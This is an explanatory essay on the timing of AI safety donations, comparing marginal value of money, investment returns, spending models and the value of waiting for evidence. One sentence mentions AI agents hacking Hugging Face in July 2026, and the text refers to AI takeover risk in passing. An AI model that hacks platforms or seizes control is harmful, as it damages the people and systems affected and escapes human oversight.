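# Whether AI safety giving opportunities improve or worsen over time

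## The question and how to measure an answer

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse, the pursuit of aims their developers never intended, or loss of human control. Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside governments and AI companies, and a small number of donors supply most of that money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, puts its AI safety commitments for the year at over $1 billion. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, lists twelve more funders, including the OpenAI Foundation (a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) and Longview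 Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors).

The money pays for research, policy work and training. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will get more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, prioritises efforts such as liability laws and datacentre certification. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes grants of up to $200,000 to people leaving other careers for the field. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says that infrastructure like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropic support, and that the government institutes in this area have struggled to keep staff.

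A donor can give to AI safety now or hold the money and give later. Which is better depends largely on whether an additional dollar will buy more or less safety later than it does now.

### Marginal value

The marginal value of money at time t, V(t), is the good that one more dollar does if a donor gives it then, on top of what everyone else is giving.

This differs from average value, which is the total good done divided by the total spent. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, William MacAskill (2019) puts the cost of eradicating smallpox at $1.6 billion in today's money, or about $27 per life saved. That is an excellent average, but donors can't fund more smallpox eradication because the disease is gone. Polio and measles, which eradicators turned to next, have proved harder and more expensive.

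*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), a blog post by a donor who normally gives away half of their income, uses a hypothetical example to show how quickly the value of an extra donation can change. Other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and the donor has $200,000 to give, either all now or split evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding if given this year but only 1% if given next year. If the good done is proportional to the percentage added, V falls to about a ninth of its former level in a year, even though the charity may be thriving. The post concedes that the expected new donors might arrive late or prefer other causes.

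V also differs from the size of the problem. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and the danger from such systems looked larger afterwards. But a dollar didn't necessarily do more good in August than in June. That depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much more money it can use well within a given time. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact. One of its grantmakers adds in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that finding founders for organisations that don't yet exist takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications.

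Nobody observes V directly. The closest measure may be a funder's bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it still makes a grant. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a commentary on global health funding, reports that in 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its bar from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, while the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 times its own benchmark to 6. If these figures are right, Coefficient's marginal grant in that area now does half as much good per dollar as before. But these bars rest on funders' estimates of their own grants, so they are rough measures even in global health, where results are much easier to count than in AI safety.

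### Improving opportunities and the decision to wait

People often treat "are opportunities getting better?" and "should I wait?" as one question. The answers can come apart in both directions, because a donor who waits also earns a return on the money, and also runs a risk that it never does any good. Waiting T years beats giving now when

(1 + r)^T × V(T)/V(0) × p > 1

where r is the yearly investment return and p is the chance that the donor still gives the money and that it can still matter. At 8% a year, money grows 1.26 times in three years. If V falls by 30% over the same period, the product is 1.26 × 0.70 = 0.88, so waiting loses even when p is 1. The break-even fall is about 21%.

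| Yearly return | Change in V over three years | p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −30% | 1 | 0.88 |
| 8% | −15% | 1 | 1.07 |
| 8% | +20% | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| 50% | −30% | 1 | 2.36 |

In the second row opportunities get worse and waiting still wins. In the third they improve and waiting loses.

The value of p depends partly on whether the donor stays committed to giving. *The case for investing to give later* (2020), by a researcher at the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, gathers evidence that individuals in the effective altruism community drift away from their charitable values at roughly 10% a year. It gives a guess of 2% for a donor who uses legal structures and trustees to bind themselves. Counting only this drift, p over three years is about 0.73 for the loosely committed donor and 0.94 for the bound one. At 8% interest, the loosely committed donor needs V to rise by about 9%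 over that time to break even. The other part of p is whether money can still matter, which depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives and what happens then.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* argues that changing opportunities don't belong in the discount rate, the rate at which a donor marks down the future, because they affect what money can achieve and not the worth of future wellbeing. A commenter replied, reasonably, that the same seems true of most other things people put into that rate. The condition above only requires that each effect be counted once, with p covering the chance that the money becomes useless and V covering how much it achieves if it doesn't.

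The return is also disputed. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, generally assumes 5% a year after inflation. One commenter proposed 50 to 100%, citing the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. Dickens replied that a few spectacular years are, if anything, weak evidence that future returns will be below the market's. At ordinary returns, V probably matters more than the return. MacAskill calculates that thirty years at 7% multiplies a donation by about 7.5, while the cost-effectiveness of different programmes can vary by a factor of tens or hundreds.

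Even if V is falling and money earns no interest, waiting can be better than giving now if opportunities are uneven. MacAskill describes a strategy of "watch then pounce". For example, the best opportunity today might be worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one worth 2 appears, and otherwise the best available declines by 20%. A donor who can wait seven years has a 52% chance of finding the better opportunity, worth 1.04 in expectation, which is slightly better than giving now. A donor who can wait only three years, and then takes the best available if nothing better has appeared, gets about 0.92. Interest at 8% would raise that to 1.10, so the choice in this example is close, but keeping one's options open is clearly worth less when there is less time.

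### What moves V

Knowledge mostly raises V, because grantees build track records that funders can judge them by and researchers find out which lines of work were dead ends. *The case for investing to give later* distinguishes learning that happens anyway from learning that the donor's own grants bring about. A donor who waits benefits only from the first kind.

Input prices have a more direct effect on how much a grant achieves. A grant pays for researchers' time and computing power, so if salaries rise by a quarter, the same grant hires a fifth fewer people. Better AI tools have the opposite effect when they let each researcher do more.

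Other donors' money usually lowers V because they take the best openings first and leave weaker ones. Some projects are exceptions because they need a minimum sum to work at all. How much money is coming is very unclear. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation, Berger accepts a rough figure of $400 billion in philanthropic assets from the OpenAI Foundation and people connected with Anthropic. If the owners spend a tenth of it each year, that is $40 billion a year across all causes. The political theorist Rob Reich objects that the wealthy have tended to give closer to 1 or 1.5% a year, and that the money may sit in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

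Money for advocacy is worth far more during a policy window, a limited period in which a policy change that was out of reach becomes possible. V for this kind of work can therefore rise and fall sharply within months, so a smooth yearly rate of change describes it badly.

The last force is the time left for funded work to be useful. If very capable AI arrives in 2030, a research group funded in 2026 has four years to contribute, while a group that starts in 2029 has only a year. Short timelines, meaning estimates that such AI is only a few years away, make giving lose value faster with delay. But they don't necessarily make a dollar given today more valuable than it would be if timelines were longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that longer timelines let the field build up more resources and a better understanding before the critical period.

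### The case for waiting and the case for giving now

In the July 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both researchers at Forethought, argue for patience on grounds that bear on every term of the condition. On returns, they think a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced it in. With tenfold growth, V could fall by almost 90% before waiting became worse than giving now. They also think V could rise, because once AI systems can replace human staff, hiring stops being difficult and intellectual work becomes cheap. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions can then find exceptionally cost-effective opportunities, such as directing AI researchers at biodefence or at working out what goes on inside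 AI models. On p, they argue that the arrival of human-level AI is not a deadline, and that most of the money should be given during the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. MacAskill does worry, though, that giving well at scale may depend on real-world learning that has to happen step by step, however much machine labour is available.

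Manifund replied a month later with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, a draft of MacAskill's has a large donor giving perhaps 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would raise that to 30 to 50%, mainly because future donors already hold AI stocks, so their money grows as fast as anyone's. A donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If they wait for it to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new donors also grows tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion is then 1% of $1 trillion. Using Berger's $40 billion instead of $100 billion, the share is still only about 2.5%.

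On that reckoning, the investment return cancels out, and waiting reduces a donor's impact whenever new donors arrive in the meantime. But this rests on the strong assumption that impact follows a donor's share of the total, which means that all the money together does a fixed amount of good however much of it there is. For the 1% share to do as much good as half does today, a trillion dollars would have to do fifty times the good that $2 billion does now. That isn't absurd with five hundred times the money, but it requires returns to diminish rather slowly, and cheap AI labour is the main reason to think they might.

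The other arguments for giving now concern lost time that later funding can't make up for. Coefficient Giving, which is preparing for a wave of new donors, holds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so resources are worth more today than in two years. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, adds that credibility with lawmakers takes years to earn and that whoever first sets the terms of a debate shapes what everyone else argues about. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in a passage under the forum copy of Manifund's reply. He argues that by the time the savings are ready, either humanity will already have lost, or it will be winning, funding will be abundant and "the points of highest leverage will be gone."

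### Different work and different donors

Treating V as a single number, as we have so far, is a simplification. Policy advocacy may be losing value while technical research gains it, or the reverse, and US tax law restricts how some money can move between them. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby only a little. A 501(c)(4) organisation is an advocacy group that may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. For a donor whose deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a (c)(4) gift costs about one and a half times as much as a (c)(3) gift of the same size, so it has to do correspondingly more good to be as worthwhile. Most AI safety money is (c)(3) money, according to *We need unhobbled donors*, so a large influx of charitable money could lower the marginal value of research grants and leave that of lobbying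 almost unchanged.

The donor's size also matters. Someone giving $10,000 has almost no effect on V, but someone giving $500 million in a year lowers it, and so has a reason to spread the money out that the small donor lacks. *The case for investing to give later* guesses that this effect becomes significant only above about $100 million. Forethought likewise considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. Small donors also have opportunities that large funders don't, such as backing a project too new for a big foundation to assess, or an AI watchdog that would lose its credibility if it took money connected with an AI company. US law also caps direct gifts to political campaigns, at $7,000 per donor according to the same essay, so investing first doesn't help someone who can already afford the maximum, and only the election date matters for when to give.

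## What mathematical models of spending say

### Early work and late work

Whether a dollar does more good early or late depends partly on the kind of work it pays for. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Ord was writing about people's working hours, but most of his reasoning also applies to the money that pays for them.

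Ord's reason for working later is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may find out afterwards that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

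Four other considerations favour early work. Course setting means finding out that the field is heading in the wrong direction and changing it, which is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers training, better management and anything else that makes a person or organisation more capable in the long term. Growth includes investment, fundraising and movement building, and Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Serial depth matters when one stage of research has to finish before the next can start. Ord is least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knows have lead times of a couple of years at most.

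The value of growth depends on how long it can continue. A movement that grows by 15% a year becomes 33 times as large in 25 years, but only 4 times as large in 10 years and 1.7 times as large in 4 years. Ord recommended putting more weight on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then about 25 years away.

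That decade is now over. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He means AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad. By his reasoning, the balance should have shifted somewhat towards direct work. So V, the marginal value of a dollar, may be rising for research on specific dangers and falling for recruitment.

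### Logarithmic returns

A spending model also needs a rule for how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as spending grows. A common choice is logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. If the good done is ln(S) when donors have spent S, the marginal dollar is worth 1/S, so doubling total spending halves the good done by the next dollar.

In essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that this is a good first approximation for fields with many separate problems. Suppose a field has about as many problems that cost $10–100 million to solve as problems that cost $1–10 million, and the expensive ones are no more valuable on average. Solving the expensive group then costs ten times as much and does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt points to US drug approvals, which have accumulated at a roughly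 steady pace although resources for drug research have grown exponentially. If AI safety works the same way and total spending to date grows by 25% a year, V falls by 20% a year.

The rule may be too pessimistic for a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. When spending rises tenfold, V falls to a tenth under logarithmic returns but only to about a third under square-root returns. However, it's unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

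Logarithmic returns give donors as a group a reason to spread their spending over time. Suppose they hold M between them and can spend in two periods, each with its own set of openings. They spend S₁ now and S₂ later, and savings earn a return r in between. The good they do is

ln(S₁) + b × ln(S₂), where S₂ = (1 + r)(M − S₁)

Here b is how good the later openings are compared with today's, multiplied by the chance that money can still matter. The donors have divided the money well when they would gain nothing by moving a dollar from one period to the other:

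1/S₁ = b(1 + r)/S₂, which gives S₁ = M/(1 + b)

If later openings are as good as current ones (b = 1), donors spend half their money now. They spend two-thirds now if later openings are half as good, and 40% if later ones are 50% better. They never put everything in one period, because the first dollars spent in an empty period do so much good. The investment return doesn't affect the split. A higher return lets each saved dollar buy more, but it also leaves the later period better funded, so each extra dollar there adds less. Under logarithmic returns to spending, these two effects cancel exactly. With many periods, the best plan is to spend a share 1 − b of the remaining money each year, where b is now the yearly factor. A 10% yearly chance that the money becomes useless therefore implies spending 10% of what remains each year.

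This result applies to the group as a whole. The equation above is the previous section's break-even condition for waiting, with an equals sign in place of the inequality. If the group's spending is about right, a small donor does the same good by giving in either period. If the others are spending too little now, the small donor should give everything now.

Manifund's case for early giving also holds under logarithmic returns, where the total good done keeps growing as spending rises. In its example, the donor's $1 billion now, alongside $1 billion from someone else, contributes ln(2), or 0.69, while $10 billion out of a $1 trillion total later contributes about 0.01. Later opportunities would have to be about seventy times as good for waiting to be the better choice.

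There is a complication, which is that Cotton-Barratt's rule concerns all the resources a field has ever received, not a fresh set of openings each year. If early and late dollars draw on the same stock of problems, spreading pays only because savings earn interest and nobody knows the deadline. Suppose there is a chance q that the critical moment comes after the first decade, and otherwise it comes after the second. Donors then maximise

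q × ln(S₁) + (1 − q) × ln(S₁ + S₂)

At 5% annual interest, the best share of the fund to spend in the first decade is 2.6 × q, capped at 100%. That is 52% when q is 0.2, and the whole fund once q passes 0.39. With no interest, it is best to spend the whole fund in the first decade whatever q is.

### A model in which leftover money has value

The post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model of this second kind. All donors act as one and choose once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, arrives at an unknown date. If donors have paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and they can spend the remaining money on other good things. If not, everyone dies. Nobody knows how much research is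 enough. The donors therefore maximise the sum, over the coming decades, of

(chance that AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance that research so far is enough) × ln(money left)

The arrival date and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions, in which a value below half the median is as likely as one above twice the median, and very large values are possible.

If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is ten years away, the best spending rate is 5% of capital a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards if AGI hasn't arrived. If the median is around 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, it is best to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

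These rates are low mainly because the model assumes money still has value after AGI. An earlier version gave leftover money no value, and its best schedule spent a much larger share of the fund each decade, or in some conditions the whole fund at once. The author dropped that version, reasoning that donors with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on safety. That's reasonable for a donor with several causes, but the earlier version is probably more relevant to a donor who thinks that money will be nearly worthless after AGI, or that charities will have far more of it than they can use.

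In this model, donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly and at a constant price, so opportunities neither improve nor decay. V changes only because research accumulates and the likely date of AGI gets closer.

In reply to a commenter, the author adapted the model to labour. People can't save working hours, but they can use them for recruiting and training instead of research. If the field has 1% of the capacity it needs, capacity-building returns 20% a year and the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to put all labour into building capacity until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This is Ord's growth argument in an extreme form. The plan effectively gives up on scenarios where AGI comes before 2050, which have a 50% probability. That makes sense only if such a small field would have almost no chance of success in them.

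### Cook and Corlouer's model

The most detailed model is the one that Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built and published with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. They concluded that the community should be spending faster. A single funder controls all the money, M, and each year spends x on research and y on influence over AI developers and governments. With the authors' best guesses filled in, the three stocks change as follows:

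Money: dM/dt = rM − x − y

Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Influence: dI/dt = y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I

The exponents on x and y determine how quickly returns diminish. Doubling yearly spending on research produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. In terms of V, a doubling lowers the value of the next research dollar by 38% and of the next influence dollar by 43%. Both drops are a little smaller than the 50% drop under logarithmic returns.

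Research and influence combine into a single quantity, preparedness, and either can partly stand in for the other. The chance that AGI goes well, Q, is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Extra preparedness does little when the field is hopelessly far behind, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is nearly certain. The funder chooses x and y over time to maximise

∫ f(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

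where f(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The last factor is a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Money left over after AGI counts for nothing.

In this model, unlike the forum model, opportunities change with time. The factor c(t) is the amount of influence a dollar buys, and it falls as more groups compete for developers' attention and more developers enter the race. Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, a fall of about 7% a year, and have it eventually reach 0.02, which makes influence fifty times as expensive as at the start. This favours early spending. The term −0.25I favours later spending, because influence fades with a half-life of 2.8 years as particular companies lose importance. Only about 8% of the influence a funder buys today is left in ten years. Research fades much more slowly, and its price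 doesn't change.

Cook and Corlouer give these approximate averages for the best yearly spending in 2022–2030, as a share of capital:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated actual spending at no more than 3% a year. Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate in every row, but difficulty has opposite effects in the first and last columns. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When safety is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder is on the flat left part of the curve and does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but there's no time to do that when AGI is a few years away.

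The model's roughly forty inputs are guesses. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". His estimates of the money available and its growth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half of the effective altruism community's total wealth in his figures. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Without that fortune, Cook's growth estimate would have been about 6% a year instead of about 20%. The main conclusion still seems to hold, because Cook and Corlouer also ran the model with 5% growth and found that the best spending rate was higher than the actual rate, though lower than in their main result.

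The margin is smaller when Cook treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain. He drew them at random from ranges and looked for the spending rate that did best on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These rates are still higher than 3%, but far below 35%.

With medium difficulty and a 2030 median, the best schedule raises the discounted chance of success by 39% compared with spending a constant 4% a year. The gain is 15% with a 2040 median, and under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. The size of the fund matters more than the timing of spending. Halving the fund lowers the chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22, and multiplying it by ten raises the chance to 0.67. Each doubling over that range adds roughly 10 percentage points, so returns to the total fund in the model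 are approximately logarithmic.

Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that lets the funder quickly spend some of the remaining money. With a year's warning and 20% of the fund available to spend, the chance of success was 56% higher, and surprisingly, the best spending rate before the alarm also rose. These fire alarm results are unreliable. Cook has since written that the implementation is "subtly problematic", as Phil Trammell had pointed out, and that he hasn't recomputed the results. The main results assume no alarm, so this problem doesn't affect them.

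A second model by the same authors is closer to Ord's distinction. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up on direct work whose benefits soon fade. If the median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up to around 3% of the stock a year at first and saves the heaviest use for around the time AGI is expected. With a 2030 median, the rate is 5–10%. Cook and Corlouer interpret both models as support for faster spending, but a good deal of the spending in the main model may be on field-building, which would count as saving in the second.

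### Equal giving until an unknown date

Dickens's May 2026 model is much simpler, and he built it to decide how fast to empty his own donor-advised fund. He assumes that money stops mattering at the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, and that if he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. He would give 20% of his starting wealth each year if the singularity were five years away, and 10% if it were ten. If the two dates are equally likely, he plans half the fund around each, which means giving 15% of the starting total a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five.

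In general, the share for year T is the sum of P(t)/t over every date t from T onwards, where P(t) is the probability of that date. Dickens tried a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, both with a median of seven years. The Pareto distribution puts more probability on very distant dates and here rules out the first three years. Both give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that, falling faster under the Pareto distribution.

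The two give similar answers at the start because a distant date adds little to the sum. A 5% chance of a date 50 years away adds 0.1 percentage points to the first year's giving, while a 5% chance of a date two years away adds 2.5. For the same reason, uncertainty raises early giving. A donor who knew the date was seven years away would give 14% a year, while one who thought 3.5 and 14 years equally likely would start at 18%. Even Ord's broad timelines, with their median of 2038, imply roughly 13% in the first year under this rule.

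The result depends on giving equal amounts, which Dickens assumes rather than derives. He spreads his giving evenly because he can't tell whether the possible compounding effects of early donations matter more than the better information available for later ones. So the model in effect treats V as flat. It also leaves out investment returns and other donors. A commenter replied that his own giving depends heavily on expecting other people's donations to increase, which in the terms used here means a falling V and giving faster at the start.

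### The supply of projects

A funder can spend only on projects that exist, which these models do not account for. Smooth formulas for diminishing returns hold only if there is always another project slightly worse than the last one. But a field may have a limited number of capable founders and grantmakers at any moment. Once funding exceeds what they can put to use, V drops sharply, and it recovers when new organisations open.

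Cotton-Barratt's simulations show how a smooth curve fitted to early results can mislead. In one, researchers work at once on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When resources double from 1,000 to 2,000 units, V falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. But at 2,484 units every problem is solved and further money has no effect. Someone who had only the early results would think returns were holding up unusually well. With 200 problems, V falls by a factor of 1.9, so the logarithmic rule works best when the series of increasingly hard problems is very long.

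AI safety doesn't seem close to running out of problems, but it is short of people and organisations, which can make it impossible to reach the spending rate that is optimal in a model. Cook and Corlouer's starting fund is $4 billion, so a 30% spending rate means $1.2 billion a year. By their figures, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer's formula does penalise such a jump heavily, since fifteen times as much research money produces only a little over twice as much new research. This penalty should shrink over time, but the formula's exponents stay fixed. They do acknowledge that funders seem short of vetting capacity and of scalable projects with high returns, and that grantmakers can seed new projects so that later money goes further.

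A commenter on the forum model suggested that Open Philanthropy sets its savings rate by whether it can find good projects, not by its AI timelines. The author replied that the best rate might indeed be irrelevant if nobody could spend more than, say, 1% a year well. Knowing the rate would still matter if funders could expand the field's capacity, because it would help them decide how much effort to put into doing so.

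The objection is therefore a reason not to give existing organisations money faster than they can use it. But it also makes early spending on new founders and grantmakers look better than the models suggest, provided AGI is far enough away for the new capacity to be used.

### Which timelines to aim at

In the spending models, success is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives, apart from a small discount in Cook and Corlouer's. Forethought questions this in its note on short timelines, which compares worlds where AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that the earliest worlds deserve the most effort because fewer people will have had time to work on them and the danger is greater. Forethought accepts both points but adds that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one.

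The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values among those in charge, and failures of collective reasoning. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The estimates are lower for 2027 than for 2035 mainly because a small group could seize power during a very fast transition, and lower for 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would have more influence.

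On these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 world is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to cut risk by that much more in a 2027 world, and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before new projects have had time to grow, so Forethought thinks they should aim at worlds closer to 2035.

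I'd be

 cautious about the exact ratios. The two researchers differ about fourfold on the value of any given world, which is far more than the differences between worlds, and Forethought says that making the estimates on another day could easily have put the 2027 worlds on top. The point about funders is sturdier, since it rests on how fast organisations can grow.

Cook and Corlouer, by contrast, looked for cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should save in case it comes late, and found few. Saving was best only when success was unlikely but a few decades of preparation could sharply improve the odds, the discount rate was low, and influence either didn't get much more expensive or didn't matter much. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a donor can prepare for 2035 by spending now. New research fields and training programmes take years to produce results, and Forethought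 notes that delaying such work sometimes has drawbacks.

Short timelines also reduce the value of slow projects less than people might expect. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today and is sometimes the larger effect.

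### Why the models disagree

For median AGI timelines of seven to ten years, the three main models give starting spending rates of 5%, about 20% and 25–35%. Most of this gap comes from whether the model assumes donors want money left over after AGI, which has little to do with AI safety projects. Only the 5% model assumes they do. These rates are therefore of little use to a donor who hasn't decided what money will be worth after AGI.

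The models are better at testing intuitions. The forum post examined whether "spend faster if AGI is near" was a mistake of the kind people make about compound growth, and found that it wasn't. Cook and Corlouer reached the same answer with quite different equations. Their sensitivity tests also show which beliefs are worth arguing about. A higher discount rate, a larger starting fund and more slowly diminishing returns each favor faster spending, while lower growth in the fund favors slower spending.

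But none of the models can show whether opportunities are improving, because each takes the answer as an input. Two of them assume a constant price of research, and Cook and Corlouer's uses Cook's guess that influence will become fifty times more expensive. If AI tools made research much cheaper each year, the same equations could favour saving. Cook and Corlouer mention this possibility and expect its effect to be small, but that judgement dates from 2022 and now looks doubtful.

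The models also assume that one funder controls all the money, or they leave out other funders. A real donor has to guess what other donors will do. If large new donors are about to arrive, the best plan for all funders together might be to spend 10% a year, while the best plan for an individual donor might be to give everything before the new donors arrive.

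## What a donor learns by waiting

The spending models take the change in V as an input. One reason V might rise is that later donors know more. A research group that opened last month can show a donor little besides a plan and some references. Two years later, a donor can see whether the group published the papers it planned and hired the people it wanted.

In *The best reason to give later*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument in general terms. He wrote that donors had rigorously assessed only a small fraction of charitable opportunities, and that speculative work such as political advocacy probably varied hugely in value, in ways nobody could yet see. He thought effective altruists' best guesses were already likely to be several times more cost-effective than their earlier ones, and he saw no reason for the improvement to stop.

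In 2020, Founders Pledge's *Investing to Give* estimated that $1 million meant to benefit the long-term future would do nine times as much good on average if the donor invested it for ten years first, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. Investing first did more good in 70% of cases, mostly because of ordinary investment returns. The high average came from learning, which many of the experts surveyed thought had a meaningful chance of making grants more than ten times as cost-effective. For gifts that help people alive today, where researchers have already learned a lot, the average was only 2.1 times. Founders Pledge warned that its survey was limited and that an influx of new funders might outweigh the gains from learning. The estimate also left out giving that builds up money or people for later use, which includes much of AI safety grantmaking.

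### What a year of evidence is worth

A small example shows how much learning can offset. Organisation A reliably does 1 unit of good per dollar. Organisation B is new, with a 30% chance of doing 3 units per dollar and a 70% chance of doing 0.2, which averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.04. A donor who has to choose today gives to B because its average is slightly higher.

Now suppose everyone will know in a year whether B is good. A donor who waits gives to B if it is good and to A if it isn't, for an expected 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 units per dollar. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before, which here is 1.6 − 1.04 = 0.56 units per dollar. If every opportunity gets worse by the same percentage during the year, waiting is still better as long as the fall is less than 35%, because 1.04/1.6 = 0.65.

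Real track records are less clear than that. Suppose the evidence is right 75% of the time, whether B is good or bad. B will look good 40% of the time (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25). When it does, it will be good 56% of the time, and a dollar given to it will do 1.775 units of good on average. When B looks bad, a dollar given to it will do only 0.55 units on average, so the donor picks A. Waiting therefore yields 0.4 × 1.775 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.31, and the break-even fall is about 21%. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, waiting yields 1.14 and the break-even fall is 8%. Interest at 8% raises the break-even fall to about 40% for perfect evidence and 27% for evidence that is right 75% of the time.

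Waiting helps only when the donor learns something that changes their choice. If B had a 60% chance of being good, the donor would pick it today and usually be right, so perfect information would justify a fall of only 15%. If B had a 10% chance, the donor would pick A and again usually be right, and perfect information would justify a fall of 17%. The example above is therefore close to the best case for waiting, because the donor is nearly indifferent between A and B.

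### Somebody has to fund the first year

In the example, the donor learns the truth about B whatever they do. *When should an effective altruist donate?* treats knowledge in roughly this way. MacAskill writes that, for almost everyone, progress in finding good charities happens independently of their own gifts, so the new information is almost free. But B produces a record only if somebody funds its first year. If nobody does, the donor faces the same choice next year, with 1.04 less whatever value opportunities have lost in the meantime.

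In AI safety, that first payment is often small and comes from a single source. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a program that gives individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. In July 2023 two of these regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, the first funding it had ever received. Neuronpedia dropped its original idea, a game, and built tools for studying the insides of AI models. Four other funders followed, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the tools. Another regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised over $2 million. Manifund picked these cases for a fundraising appeal, so they are little evidence of how often a first grant turns out well. But without the $2,500, a donor waiting in 2023 to see how Neuronpedia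 did would have had no results to judge.
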